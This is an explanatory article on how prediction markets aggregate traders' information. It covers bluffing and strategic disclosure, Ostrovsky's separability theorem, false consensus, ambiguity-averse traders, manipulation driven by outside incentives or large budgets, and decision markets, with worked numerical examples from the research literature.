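When Alice has tails, bluffing and trading honestly earn her the same amount, so she is willing to choose between them at random. Bob knows how often she bluffs and discounts her price correctly, yet she still earns more than she would by always being honest. The extra profit comes entirely from the times when she has heads and tells the truth. Because Bob suspects a bluff, he moves the price only as far as 0.75, and she profits by moving it the rest of the way. She bluffs more often as heads becomes more likely, from about 15 per cent when h is 0.25 to about 62 per cent when h is 0.8.

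Alice's bluff depends on the restriction on her moves. She earns 28.8 dollars on average in this equilibrium, more than the 21.6 she would earn if she were honest and Bob knew it, but less than the 34.7 she could earn by staying silent. When she sets the price at 0.50, the chance of Yes is 3/8, so a trader who had seen neither coin could expect to gain 3.2 dollars by moving the price to 0.375. Gao and colleagues show that this cannot happen if Alice can pick any price, because her first price must then equal the probability of Yes given that she has set it. The example proves that a bluff can persist in equilibrium even when the opponent fully expects it, but without the restriction Alice would stay silent in this market.

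### Signals that are dependent in both senses

Many signals depend on each other both before and after the outcome is known, so they are neither symptoms with unrelated errors nor unrelated ingredients. For example, two engineers on a project may have overlapping signals because they read the same progress report, but also complementary ones because each knows about a different component.

By the mutual-information identity, overlap reduces the gain from waiting, while dependence given the outcome increases it. Honest reporting can therefore still be the best strategy if the overlap is large enough, as in the earlier example where Bob had an even chance of having seen Alice's own coin.

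Gao and colleagues give an example that has an honest equilibrium. Each trader's signal is high or low, and the table shows the probability of each combination of signals.

| Alice's signal | Bob's signal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| High | Low | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Low | High | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Low | Low | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The market opens at 0.45, the probability of Yes before anyone sees a signal. A high signal raises Alice's belief to 0.71, and a low one reduces it to 0.31. Suppose Bob expects Alice to be honest but would treat silence as no information. With a high signal, Alice expects to make 14.3 dollars from honesty, 11.7 from silence and 8.5 from pretending that her signal is low. With a low signal, she expects to make 4.2 dollars from honesty and 3.5 from silence, and to lose 2.0 by pretending that her signal is high. Alice therefore does best by being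 honest, as expected when signals are almost independent given the outcome. Here, the mutual information between the signals is 0.022 bits before the outcome is known and 0.002 bits given the outcome.

Checking three prices is not enough to prove that honesty is an equilibrium. Gao and colleagues show that, when Alice's signal has two possible values, honesty is an equilibrium if her expected profit falls steadily as her first price moves from the honest one toward the price her other signal would justify. The example meets this condition.

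Gao and colleagues also show that when Alice's signal has two values, in any equilibrium she is honest, leaves the price at the prior, or mixes. When she mixes, she always sets some price r after one signal, and after the other she chooses at random between r and the honest price. They did not prove that an equilibrium always exists, and their result does not determine which of these strategies applies in a given market.

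### Computing the best partial disclosure

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, made the problem easier by changing the game so that Alice commits in advance to a disclosure rule, which sets how likely she is to send each message after each signal. Bob knows the rule, so she can hide information but cannot surprise him by breaking it. Kong and Schoenebeck justify the commitment by supposing that the game is repeated, so other traders eventually learn to interpret her messages.

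When Alice's signal has two possible values, the solution can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the probability Bob gives to one of these values after hearing Alice's message, and the height of the curve is the profit he then expects from his own signal. Under a disclosure rule, each message moves Bob's probability to a point on the axis, and by Bayes' rule the average of these points must equal his starting probability. Alice wants the average height of the curve at these points to be as low as possible.

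If the curve is shaped like an arch, Alice should reveal everything, because that moves Bob's belief about her signal to one of the ends, where the curve is lowest. Conditionally independent signals produce this shape. Independent signals produce a bowl, and Alice should then reveal nothing. In the coin market, for instance, Bob's signal is worth 0.311 bits if he knows nothing about Alice's coin. If she reveals it honestly, his signal is worth 0 bits when she has tails and 1 bit when she has heads, for an average of 0.5.

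When the curve is part bowl and part arch, partial disclosure can be best, even for a signal with only two values. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, Alice does best by always sending the same message after one value. After the other value, she sends that message 18 per cent of the time and otherwise sends one that reveals her signal. The probabilities they list imply the following expected profits in dollars, with b = 100.

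| Alice's first move | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| Full disclosure | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Best partial disclosure | 14.0 | 8.5 |

Once Bob knows Alice's signal, his own is worth 0.240 bits if hers has the first value but only 0.012 bits if it has the second. Alice sometimes sends the second value's message when she has the first, so that message now covers some cases where Bob's signal is worth more along with those where it is worth little. When Bob hears this shared message, his signal is worth only 0.021 bits. If Alice did this much more often, his signal would become valuable after the shared message too.

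Under this rule, Alice both withholds and bluffs. The market opens at 0.45. After one signal, she believes the probability of Yes is 0.73 but buys only until the price reaches 0.64. After the other, she believes it is 0.24 and usually moves the price there, but 18 per cent of the time she bluffs by buying until the price reaches 0.64. Unlike in the restricted coin game, a trader with no other information can't expect to profit by betting against the bluffing price, because 0.64 is the true probability of Yes given that she has set that price.

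Real traders make no binding commitments, but *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* proves that, for any smooth enough scoring rule, the market without commitment still has an approximate equilibrium in which Alice follows the best rule as closely as one likes. Suppose Bob expected her to follow a worse rule. If she secretly switched to the best one, he would misread her prices and earn no more than if he had known about the switch. Their profits add up to a fixed sum, so the switch would benefit her, and the worse rule could not have been an equilibrium. The argument works only if Alice can learn Bob's signal from his price, which a tiny change to her rule can ensure.

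The paper's title refers to Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about how a sender should choose what a receiver learns in order to influence the receiver's decision. A prediction market has no obvious receiver, since neither Alice nor Bob makes a decision, but the paper derives an imaginary one from the scoring rule. The expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the forecaster's belief, and any such function also describes how well someone with that belief could do in some decision problem. The imaginary receiver is someone facing that problem. Bob's expected profit is how much his signal would improve the receiver's decisions, so Alice's task is to tell the receiver whatever makes Bob's signal least useful.

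This translation lets the paper borrow algorithms from work on persuasion. One of them lays a fine grid over the beliefs that Alice's messages could produce, calculates Bob's profit at each grid point, and uses linear programming to find the mixture of points that averages to the prior and gives Bob the least expected profit. It works for the logarithmic rule and can approximate the best disclosure as closely as the user wants. However, the running times of this algorithm and Kong and Schoenebeck's original method both grow exponentially with the number of values Alice's signal can take. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest merging similar signals first.

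## Does the final price still reflect what the traders know?

In the coin market, the final price is always correct, whether Alice starts by bluffing or by staying silent. Someone who reads the price only when the market closes therefore doesn't need every earlier trade to be honest. People who act on the price before Alice has finished trading are at risk.

That market has a known last trade, after which Alice has no reason to hide anything. If traders can always trade again, each might wait forever for the others, and the price might never move.

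### Ostrovsky's theorem

For a large class of contracts, rational traders cannot leave the price wrong forever. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proved this for market scoring rules with a finite number of risk-neutral traders who share a common prior. The traders take turns in a fixed order, with infinitely many turns in a limited period to approximate continuous trading. Their signals can be related in any way, but together they determine the contract's value.

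According to the theorem, in every Nash equilibrium the price of a separable contract converges to the value implied by all the signals. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no trader can gain by changing their own plan, so the result also covers every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It holds for any prior, any opening price and any scoring rule under which honesty is the only best report. Convergence means that the probability of an error larger than any given size approaches zero over time.

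Separability has a precise definition. A contract with value X is non-separable if there are a probability distribution P over the possible situations and a price v such that:

- P gives some chance to a situation in which X is not equal to v, and
- every trader, after any signal that is possible under P, expects X to be exactly v on average.

If no such P and v exist, the contract is separable. P need not be the traders' prior, because their beliefs change as they watch each other trade and the definition has to rule out every set of beliefs at which they could get stuck.

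The proof follows an imaginary onlooker who has no signal but sees every price and knows the traders' strategies. The onlooker's beliefs cannot drift in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to raise a probability tomorrow should raise it today. Beliefs with this property form a martingale, and because they are bounded, they must eventually settle. If they settle while the contract's value is still uncertain, then by separability some trader has one possible signal that makes the contract look more valuable than the onlooker thinks, and another that makes it look less valuable. Whatever the price, at least one of those signals would make it worth correcting. The trader's expected profit from a single correction therefore stays above some fixed positive amount, however late the round.

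In the market on whether two coins both landed heads, with b = 100, that amount is 21.6 dollars for Alice if the onlooker has learned nothing. This is her average profit from correcting a price of 0.25, and she would earn more if the price rested anywhere else. She may pass up this profit at first, since waiting for Bob can earn her 34.7 dollars. But her expected earnings from the whole market are finite, so the amount she expects from the remaining rounds must shrink toward zero as the market continues. Eventually these remaining earnings fall below 21.6 dollars, and she would do better to abandon her plan and correct the price.

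The onlooker might instead learn the correct value while the price stays at a different one. Then any trader, or even the onlooker, could profit by correcting the price.

### Contracts on which everyone can agree and be wrong

Now suppose the contract pays if the two coins match. Alice sees heads and thinks there is an even chance that Bob's coin is also heads, so she values the contract at 0.50. She would value it the same if she had seen tails, and so would Bob, whichever side he saw. If the market opens at 0.50, neither has a reason to trade, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction. The price never moves from 0.50, even though Alice and Bob could work out whether the contract pays by combining what they know.

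Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. Nobody is lying, and asking the traders to announce their honest probabilities would not help.

Ostrovsky gives a test, based on earlier work by Peter DeMarzo and Costis Skiadas, that distinguishes the two coin contracts. A contract is separable if, for every price v, one can assign a number to each signal each trader could receive so that the traders' numbers have a positive sum whenever the contract is worth more than v and a negative sum whenever it is worth less. For the contract on two heads and a price between 0 and 1, heads can count as 1 and tails as −2. The sum is then 2 for two heads, −1 for one head and −4 for no heads, as required.

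No numbers work in the matching-coins example. The totals for two heads and for two tails would both have to be positive, and the totals for the two mixed results would both have to be negative. But each pair of totals includes every signal's number exactly once, so both pairs have the same sum.

The test implies that a contract is separable if its value never falls as some sum of the traders' signals rises. If each trader knows one committee member's vote, a contract on whether the motion passes is separable, but a contract on whether the number of Yes votes is even is not. A contract is also separable if the signals are conditionally independent and we treat the probability they jointly imply as its value. Each signal multiplies the odds by its own factor, so the log odds are a sum.

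Ordinary questions can have the same structure as the matching coins example. Suppose a company opens a market on whether its two factories will together hit a production target exactly. One trader knows whether the first factory will be one unit over or one unit under, and another knows this about the second. The company hits the target only if one factory is over and the other is under, so if both outcomes are equally likely at each factory, both traders accept a price of 0.50. A contract on whether production will exceed the target would be separable.

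Ostrovsky proves only that, for some prior and in some equilibrium, the price of a non-separable contract can fail to reflect everything the traders know. If each coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, Alice's honest price is 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails, so Bob can tell what she saw. Ostrovsky notes that for almost every prior, the price comes to reflect all the traders' information in any equilibrium in which they do not randomise. Whether this also holds when they randomise is an open question.

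But the incentive to break such a deadlock can be tiny. With b = 100, Alice expects to earn about two cents from the trade that reveals her coin, and Bob then expects to earn about 69 dollars. Each would much rather the other traded first. Alice's trade involves about four shares, so a fee of one cent a share would make it unprofitable.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that a small change in what the traders know can also remove separability. They let traders buy more signals in every period and find that, as the cost falls, nearly all contracts come to aggregate information, whatever the traders knew at the start. In the market on matching coins, Alice would pay up to 69.3 dollars to see Bob's coin.

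### Choosing what to trade

An operator can sometimes break a false consensus by adding a contract. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) describes a market on whether a candidate will win a US presidential election. A voter in Iowa knows whether the candidate will win that state's caucus. An analyst in Washington knows whether winning or losing Iowa would lead to the presidency, but not which will happen. If all four combinations of what the two might know are equally likely, both value the contract at 0.50, as in the market on matching coins. If the operator also offers a contract on the Iowa result, the voter's trades change its price, and the analyst can use that price to correct the price of the presidential contract.

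The paper calls a set of contracts informative about an event if the set is separable and its final prices correspond to only one possible probability of the event. The second condition rules out cases such as a contract that always pays a dollar, which is separable and correctly priced at a dollar whatever the event's probability. Separability is a property of the whole set, and in one of the paper's examples, two contracts that are each non-separable become separable when the market offers both.

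An operator who doesn't know how information is spread among the traders needs a complete market to be certain of learning the probability of every event. A complete market usually has one contract for every possible situation, and a US presidential election has more than 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of state results. Even if the operator is interested in only one event, and that event covers half of all situations, the market may still need almost half as many contracts, or hundreds of trillions for the election.

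If the operator knows which signals each trader might receive, and those signals together identify the situation, one contract is enough. The operator assigns each possible signal a different power of ten, and the contract pays the sum of the numbers for the signals that occurred. With two coins, Alice's heads and tails might count as 1 and 10, and Bob's as 100 and 1,000. A payoff of 1,001 means Alice had heads and Bob had tails. The contract is separable because its value is a sum of one number per signal, but few traders would find it natural. Picking the smallest informative set from a list of more natural contracts is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

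Real markets rarely offer contracts chosen in this way, so Chen and colleagues conclude that prices in those markets probably don't reflect everything the traders know. Galanis used only separable contracts in the 2026 markets with language-model traders so that Ostrovsky's theorem would apply.

### Traders who dislike risk or doubt their own probabilities

Ostrovsky assumes that traders care only about expected profit. *Information Aggregation and Allocative Efficiency in Smooth Markets* (Iyer, Johari and Moallemi, 2014) allows them to be risk-averse, in a market with a contract for every outcome that matters to their payoffs. Its result requires each trader's holdings to settle eventually. It also requires the price of buying a very small amount to eventually equal the price of selling it, which market makers based on scoring rules ensure under mild conditions. The result does not cover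 the many exchanges that set a minimum price step, because the step keeps those two prices apart.

Under these conditions, each trader's own signal eventually adds nothing to what the trading history reveals. But the traders' combined signals may still add something, as in the example of the two coins that must match, where neither coin is informative alone. Iyer and colleagues therefore also assume that signals are conditionally independent, or a somewhat weaker version of this, and prove that the market then reveals all the information.

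Even so, the final price may not equal the probability. A farmer who believes the chance of a drought is 10 per cent might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if one occurs, because that is when the farmer would most need the money. According to Iyer and colleagues, prices generally include an adjustment for such preferences, but a single risk-neutral trader is enough to remove it.

Doubt about the probabilities themselves does more damage. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) studies traders who hold a range of probabilities and judge every trade by the least favourable one. Its main example is a contract that pays if Britain votes for Brexit. One trader knows only whether the referendum will be cancelled, and the other knows only whether Britain will vote against Brexit. The contract is separable because it pays in only one of the three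 possible situations.

Suppose Britain will vote for Brexit and the market opens at 0. The first trader knows that the vote will take place and thinks the chance of Brexit is somewhere between 0 and one half. Buying would lose money if the true chance were 0, so this trader leaves the price at 0. A trader who knew that the vote was cancelled would also leave it there, so the second trader learns nothing and, for similar reasons, does the same.

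If the market opens at 0.30 instead, the first trader again does nothing, but this time the second trader learns something from it, because someone who knew that the vote was cancelled would have moved the price to 0. The second trader already knows that the vote will not go against Brexit and now concludes that it will take place, so he or she moves the price to 1. An operator with no information can therefore affect what the market reveals by choosing the opening price.

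This failure persists however narrow the range of probabilities is, as long as it includes 0. An LMSR never quotes a price of exactly 0, but the paper has other examples in which no belief rules out any situation. In some examples, the market gets stuck at any of several opening prices. Galanis and colleagues define a stricter class, strongly separable contracts, for which the price does come to reflect what such traders know, and their laboratory markets supported this. But they prove that no contract is strongly separable for every way of dividing information among traders. In the Brexit example, a contract on whether the referendum will take place is strongly separable, but its price would not show who will win.

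### How long it takes

Honest traders reach agreement fairly quickly. Kong and Schoenebeck show that if traders take turns announcing their beliefs about a Yes/No question, then after at most 2/ε rounds, no trader's signal would give more than ε bits of information to someone who has heard the announcements. For a threshold of 0.01 bits, worth 69 cents in a market with b = 100, the limit is 200 rounds. The limit is far higher if traders announce only whether their belief is high, medium or low compared with an onlooker's.

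Agreement of this kind suggests that the price reflects most of what the traders know if their signals are conditionally independent. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, under this condition, the information still missing from the announcements is worth at most ε times the number of traders. For ten traders and the same threshold, that is 6.93 dollars. The bound fails for the matching coins, where each signal alone is worth nothing but the two together are worth 69.3 dollars. When signals are conditionally independent, the bound also covers traders who announce only part of what they know. The limit on the number of rounds does not cover them, because they might reveal nothing useful for a long time.

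Ostrovsky's theorem puts no limit on how many rounds of trading it may take for the price to reflect what the traders know. Ostrovsky reports that Dimitrov and Sami showed in 2008 that when signals are independent and later payments are not discounted, no equilibrium is certain to resolve all uncertainty after a finite number of rounds. A language-model agent that trades every five minutes has 288 turns a day, but we can't tell from the theorem whether that is enough.

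A known closing time helps the final price reflect what the traders know, because those who have been waiting must act by their last turn. If the market closes unexpectedly, the price may leave out what they know. In the earlier example with Ann, Ben and Cal, a market that closed after three of its six turns might end at its opening price.

The theorem also covers every equilibrium without proving that one exists. Truthful trading is an equilibrium when signals are conditionally independent, but Ostrovsky leaves open whether an equilibrium always exists when payments are not discounted. The theorem would not apply to traders' behavior in a market with no equilibrium.

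Collusion raises a further problem in another kind of market Ostrovsky studied, where dealers set prices and some people trade for reasons unrelated to information. With one informed trader and a finite number of trading periods, the last price gets closer to the true value as the number of periods grows. With several informed traders, the proof relies on an extra assumption. Ostrovsky could not rule out an equilibrium in which two fully informed traders keep the price wrong and share moderate profits, each ready to correct the price if the other breaks the arrangement. Two colluding traders would have less to gain in an LMSR. If nobody else trades, their combined profit depends only on the opening and closing prices and is highest on average when the closing price reflects everything they know.

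All these results assume that traders are paid only by the market. The proof of Ostrovsky's theorem needs this assumption because it requires that no trader pass up a profitable correction for ever. Suppose Alice has tails in the market on whether both coins are heads, and someone will pay her 50 dollars if the price closes at 0.25 or above. Moving the price from 0.25 to 0 would earn her only 28.8 dollars, so she leaves it alone. If Bob has heads, he cannot make the correction either, because he has not seen Alice's coin.

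## What changes when a trader gains from the price itself?

The 50 dollars keep the price wrong partly because Bob doesn't know about them. If he did, he might read Alice's silence differently. When a trader has an outside incentive, how much information still reaches the price depends largely on what the other traders know about that incentive.

In 2005 and 2006, employees at General Electric's energy division traded contracts on new technology ideas (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014, *Market manipulation with outside incentives*). The ideas with the highest average price over the last five days won research funding, so anyone with a favourite idea gained from a high price whether or not the idea was good. A program that trades for someone who owns a related asset can have the same incentive to raise the price.

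A stake in the event is different from a stake in the price. A vaccine maker earns more in a bad flu season, but its trades don't affect how bad the season is, so if it is risk-neutral it should trade as though it had no stake. But if health officials order vaccine based on the market's forecast, the maker gains from a high market price even in a mild season.

### Paying to be believed

In Chen and colleagues' model, Alice trades once in an LMSR market and then Bob trades once. Alice also receives an outside payment that rises with the final price, and Bob knows this. Since neither trades again, the payment is Alice's only reason to mislead him.

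In one of their examples, scaled to b = 100, Alice receives a dollar for every cent of the final price. Her signal is good 90 per cent of the time and Bob's is good 60 per cent of the time, independently. The event's probability is 1 if both signals are good, 0.90 if only Bob's is good, 0.10 if only Alice's is good, and 0 if both are bad. Based on her own signal alone, Alice estimates the probability at 0.64 when her signal is good and 0.54 when it is bad.

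Suppose Bob trusts Alice. If her signal is bad, she can enter 0.64 instead of 0.54, which lowers her expected market profit by $2.10. Bob's final price is then 10 cents too high whichever signal he has, so she collects an extra $10. Honest trading is therefore not an equilibrium.

When Alice has a good signal, she can still convince Bob that it is good by entering a price so high that it would not be worth entering if her signal were bad. The table gives the expected market profit, in dollars, that she loses compared with trading honestly.

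| Alice's price | Cost if her signal is good | Cost if her signal is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.747 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.827 | 10.0 | 22.0 |

The trader gains 10 dollars if Bob believes her signal is good. Entering 0.747 after a bad signal would cost her the whole 10 dollars, while entering it after a good signal costs her only 2.80. In equilibrium, she enters 0.747 after a good signal and 0.54 after a bad one. Bob can therefore tell which signal she has, and the final price is exactly what it would have been if she had traded honestly and he had believed her. But after a good signal, anyone who reads the price before Bob trades sees 0.747, a probability that nobody in the market believes.

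Alice's 2.80 dollars go to Bob, because their market profits add up to a fixed sum. Chen and colleagues compare her move to education in Michael Spence's model of the job market, where able workers get a degree that teaches them nothing, because getting it takes them less effort than it takes others. Similarly, exaggeration costs less money for a trader whose true belief is already high.

### When no price is convincing

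To find out whether Alice can prove a good signal, take each of her signals in turn and find the highest price she would enter if it convinced Bob that her signal was good. This ceiling is the price r above her belief f at which

b D(f, r) = expected extra outside payment from being believed

where D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which her price always reveals her signal if and only if the ceiling after a good signal is at least as high as the ceiling after a bad one. Here the ceilings are 0.827 and 0.747.

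If the payment is small enough, the honest price is already above the bad-signal ceiling and Alice need not exaggerate. In the example, this is true of payments up to about 21 cents for each cent of the final price. Independent signals always meet the condition, because being believed is then worth the same to her after either signal. (These are the same signals that lead traders with several turns to stay silent.)

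The condition can fail when a liar has more to gain than an honest trader. In another example from the paper, the event is rare and the two signals nearly always disagree. For one value of the example's free parameter, Alice believes 0.04 after a good signal and 0.02 after a bad one. After a bad signal, she is 98 per cent sure that Bob's is good. If it is, convincing him that hers is good too would raise his price from 0.02 to 1, so being believed is worth about 96 dollars to her on average. After a good signal, Bob's is probably bad, and being believed is worth only about 4 dollars. The ceilings are 0.12 after a good signal and 0.66 after a bad one, so Alice would pay more to support a lie than to support the truth. Bob has no reason to trust any high price, and some information is lost in every equilibrium.

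Information can be lost even when a trader could prove her signal. Economists call an equilibrium separating if different signals lead to different prices, and pooling if they sometimes lead to the same one. The first example also has a pooling equilibrium. In it, Alice enters 0.64 whatever her signal, and Bob would take any other price to mean that her signal was bad. He learns nothing from her and closes the market at 0.99 or 0.09, depending on his own signal.

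Chen and colleagues argue that separation is more natural than pooling. They suggest Bob should assume that Alice never misreports when doing so would leave her worse off than honesty, however he interpreted her report. This rules out equilibria in which Alice spends more than she needs to prove what she knows, and it rules out pooling when an honest price would already convince Bob. But it doesn't rule out pooling at 0.64 in the example, and their formulas imply that Alice would prefer that to separating. Her outside payment averages $63 in both equilibria, while misreporting costs her an average of $0.21 if she pools and $2.52 if she separates.

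Separation also requires Bob to be certain that Alice has the outside incentive. Suppose he thinks she only might have it. If she doesn't, she enters 0.64 after a good signal, since she has no reason to pay to prove the signal was good. But if Bob believed that price, she would also enter it when she had the incentive and a bad signal, paying 2.10 dollars to gain 10. So he has to discount 0.64 even when an honest trader enters it. Chen and colleagues show that full separation is impossible whenever the probability that Alice has the incentive is strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the outside payment is large enough to make an honest price unconvincing. On an exchange that identifies accounts only by wallet, other traders will seldom be certain whether a trader has such an incentive.

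### A second market as the outside incentive

The outside gain can come from another market. In Dimitrov and Sami's 2010 paper on linked markets, as Chen and colleagues describe it, Alice trades in one market, Bob trades in a second market on a correlated event, and Alice then trades in the second. A misleading price in the first market may lead Bob to make a mistake in the second, which Alice can profit from correcting. The paper derives properties of the traders' equilibrium profits, not their strategies.

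Unequal stakes make this kind of deception attractive. Take the earlier pair of conditionally independent signals, each right 80 per cent of the time, and suppose that two markets ask the same question, the first with b = 10 and the second with b = 100. Alice's signal points to Yes. If she trades honestly in the first market, she expects to earn 1.9 dollars there and nothing more after Bob has traded in the second. If she pretends that her signal points to No and Bob believes her, she loses 6.4 dollars in the first market and gains 56 in the second. In a single market with b = 100, the same bluff lost money because misleading Bob cost ten times as much. So conditional independence no longer guarantees honesty when a trader can mislead people cheaply in one place and profit in another. (Bob, if he knew she would trade in the second market, would have good reason to distrust the first.)

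### A manipulator who doesn't mind losing

Alice can prove her signal only because she cares about losing money. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) studies a manipulator who doesn't care about losing money. One example is a junior professor awaiting a tenure decision, who trades in a market on how many citations their own paper will receive. The manipulator has no signal, trades first, and wants only the highest possible final price.

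If Bob knows that he faces a manipulator, he ignores the trade, and no information is lost because the trade contained none. If he has not considered that possibility, the manipulator imitates an honest trader with the best possible signal, and Bob believes the trade is honest. If Bob is unsure, always imitating the best signal can fail, because he will suspect a price that manipulators choose often and honest traders choose rarely.

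Suppose the event has a probability of 0.50, Bob has no information of his own, and he thinks the first trader is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator. An honest trader has a 5 per cent chance of receiving a signal that justifies a price of 0.95, a 25 per cent chance of one that justifies 0.80, and otherwise receives one that justifies about 0.36. If the manipulator always entered 0.95, Bob would nearly always be right to distrust that price and would move it back to 0.52. He would then fully believe a price of 0.80, so the manipulator would switch to it. In equilibrium, the manipulator enters 0.95 a quarter of the time and 0.80 the rest of the time, and Bob moves the price to 0.575 in either case. Huang and Shoham prove that the manipulator always chooses at random among the signals above some cutoff, and that sometimes only the best signal is above it.

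Honest traders lose more than Bob does. When an honest trader has excellent evidence for 0.95, the price falls to 0.575 because Bob can't tell that trader from a manipulator.

Huang and Shoham propose capping how far a trader may move the price in one turn, to limit the damage when honest traders don't suspect manipulation. Trading then takes several rounds. A trader who moves the price by less than the cap has shown what price they want, while a manipulator imitating an extreme signal usually keeps pushing the price for longer. The operator therefore stops the market once all traders but one have revealed their signals, and uses the price at that point.

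They simulated this with two to four traders, 100 possible signals each, and caps from 1 to 50 cents. In the two-trader markets they report in detail, stopping early gave a more accurate price on average than trading to the end at every cap, and at best had about a tenth of the error. With small enough caps, the manipulator finished last in more than 80 per cent of cases for most signal distributions, compared with half the time without a cap. The rule worked least well when honest traders usually had high signals too, because they then looked like manipulators.

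The cap slows the market, and the number of rounds grows exponentially as the cap shrinks, although the best caps often needed fewer than ten rounds. If the cap is so small that every trader would use the full allowance whatever their signal, their moves reveal nothing, and the price may cycle without ever reaching the right value. Stopping early also loses any information the last trader had yet to reveal, even if that trader is honest. Huang and Shoham found this loss negligible in markets without a manipulator, but attributed that mostly to the bell-shaped signal distributions they used.

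Their honest traders are also myopic, so they ignore the reasons to withhold information that return when a cap gives everyone several turns instead of one. The simulated manipulator also doesn't adapt to the stopping rule, for example by imitating a less extreme signal to finish first.

### Can a manipulator make the price more accurate?

In the example with prices of 0.95 and 0.80, the final price averages 0.50 over all the honest traders and manipulators whom Bob might face. As long as his suspicion is correct on average, manipulation adds noise to the price but doesn't bias it. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that this noise can even improve forecasts.

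Hanson and Oprea adapt a standard model of stock trading by the economist Albert Kyle. In it, a market maker sees the total of all orders but can't tell informed ones from the random orders of "noise traders", and sets the price at the contract's expected value given that total. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator with a target price, whose loss grows with the square of the distance between the price and the target. The other participants don't know the target, only its average and how much it varies. They correct for the manipulator's average push, so it doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable remainder acts like extra noise trading, from which informed traders profit.

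In the simplest version of Kyle's model, manipulation improves accuracy only by attracting more informed traders. Suppose the contract's value has a standard deviation of 20 cents, and total uninformed orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. A single informed trader expects to earn 100 dollars, and the price removes half of the uncertainty about the value, measured as variance. Two informed traders would expect only 47 dollars each, so if the research costs 60 dollars, only one person does it. If a manipulator doubles the standard deviation of uninformed orders, two researchers can expect 94 dollars each, while three could expect only 58. A second person therefore does the research, and the price removes two-thirds of the uncertainty. If nobody new had entered, the existing researcher would have traded twice as much and accuracy would not have changed.

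So the argument needs people who can acquire information and have enough money to trade on it. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), the first version of the paper, assumes that traders are risk-neutral. Bayesian Investor's *Manipulating futures markets* (2004) calls this unrealistic, since a risk-averse trader will limit their bets against a wrong price. A reply on the same page defends the assumption for thin markets, where the sums are small compared with traders' wealth. That defence is weaker for today's exchanges, where a single position can reach millions of dollars. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, restates the prediction for real-money markets that almost anyone can enter, so it doesn't cover a company market with a dozen employees.

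The other traders must also have a fair idea of what the manipulator wants. Huang and Shoham object that Hanson and Oprea assume everyone knows the average and variance of the manipulator's target, so it is unsurprising that traders can cancel the manipulator's average effect on the price. They add that the result concerns average accuracy and doesn't apply to market scoring rules. If traders underestimate how badly someone wants a high price in one market, the price there will be too high, and offsetting errors in other markets won't help someone who relies on that one forecast.

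Rothschild and Sethi (2015) found that a well-funded trader in a human market, the Intrade exchange's 2012 US presidential market, made a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation. The market still forecast accurately overall.

### How long can a large trader hold the price?

A rich trader can move a price without deceiving anyone. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale" with a much larger budget, over 100 rounds of trading. In each round, the ordinary traders receive noisy readings of the event's true value, update their valuations and place orders. The market matches buyers with sellers at a single price, then moves the price in the direction of any excess demand. The whale values the contract at 0.60, which is 0.10 above the contract's expected true value, and never updates that valuation.

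The whale needed about 40 per cent of all the money in the market, or 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error. Smart and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation in which each trader's order is proportional to their budget and to the gap between their valuation and the price. Buying and selling then balance when

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's valuation error

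A whale who holds 40 per cent of the money and overvalues the contract by ten cents makes the price four cents too high. The formula contains no threshold, so the share of the money needed to cause that error depends on how wrong the whale is. A whale who overvalued the contract by 40 cents would cause the same error with a tenth of the money.

In this formula, the error lasts as long as the whale keeps both its share of the money and its mistaken valuation, although Smart and colleagues describe such distortions as temporary. The error fades as the whale loses money to better-informed traders. In the simulations, those traders earned more when a whale was present.

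How quickly a single shock to the price fades depends on how the other traders learn. In the paper's approximation, an error halves in about 14 rounds if the price closes 5 per cent of the gap to the traders' average valuation each round and traders give their previous valuation a weight of 0.3, the model's usual setting. If traders also herd, giving the market price half the weight in their valuations, halving takes about 35 rounds. If they copy the price entirely, the error never fades. Herding had a milder effect in the simulations, in which the whale held 30 per cent of the money. Low and moderate herding hardly changed the speed of recovery, while complete herding slowed it and made the price oscillate. The rounds are abstract, so they cannot be converted into hours or days.

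The simulation tests only part of Hanson and Oprea's argument. Informed traders profit from the whale, but each trader's expertise is fixed, so higher profits can't lead anyone to become better informed. The whale's behaviour is also fixed. It has a mistaken belief rather than an outside incentive, and ignores its own effect on the price. Bayesian Investor expects an experienced manipulator to be much more patient than one who quickly drives a price from 55 to 10, and so to spend less money.

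## What happens when a decision depends on the market?

A trader with an outside incentive may want a false price. When an organisation uses market prices to choose what to do, even a trader who cares only about market profit can gain from a false price.

A decision market is a set of markets, one for each possible action, whose prices guide the choice. For example, a company will build one of two products, A or B, and wants the one more likely to succeed. It opens an LMSR market on whether A will succeed if the company builds it, and another on B. When trading ends, it applies a decision rule, which turns the prices into a chosen action or into a probability for each action. The simplest is the max rule, which picks the action with the highest price. The company builds that product and pays the traders in that product's market according to the result. It cancels all trades in the other market,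 because nobody will learn whether the other product would have succeeded.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) note in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that Hanson proposed markets of this kind in 1999 without analysing their incentives. Cancelling the trades seems fair because traders in market A get their money back if the company builds B, so they need to think only about what would happen if it built A.

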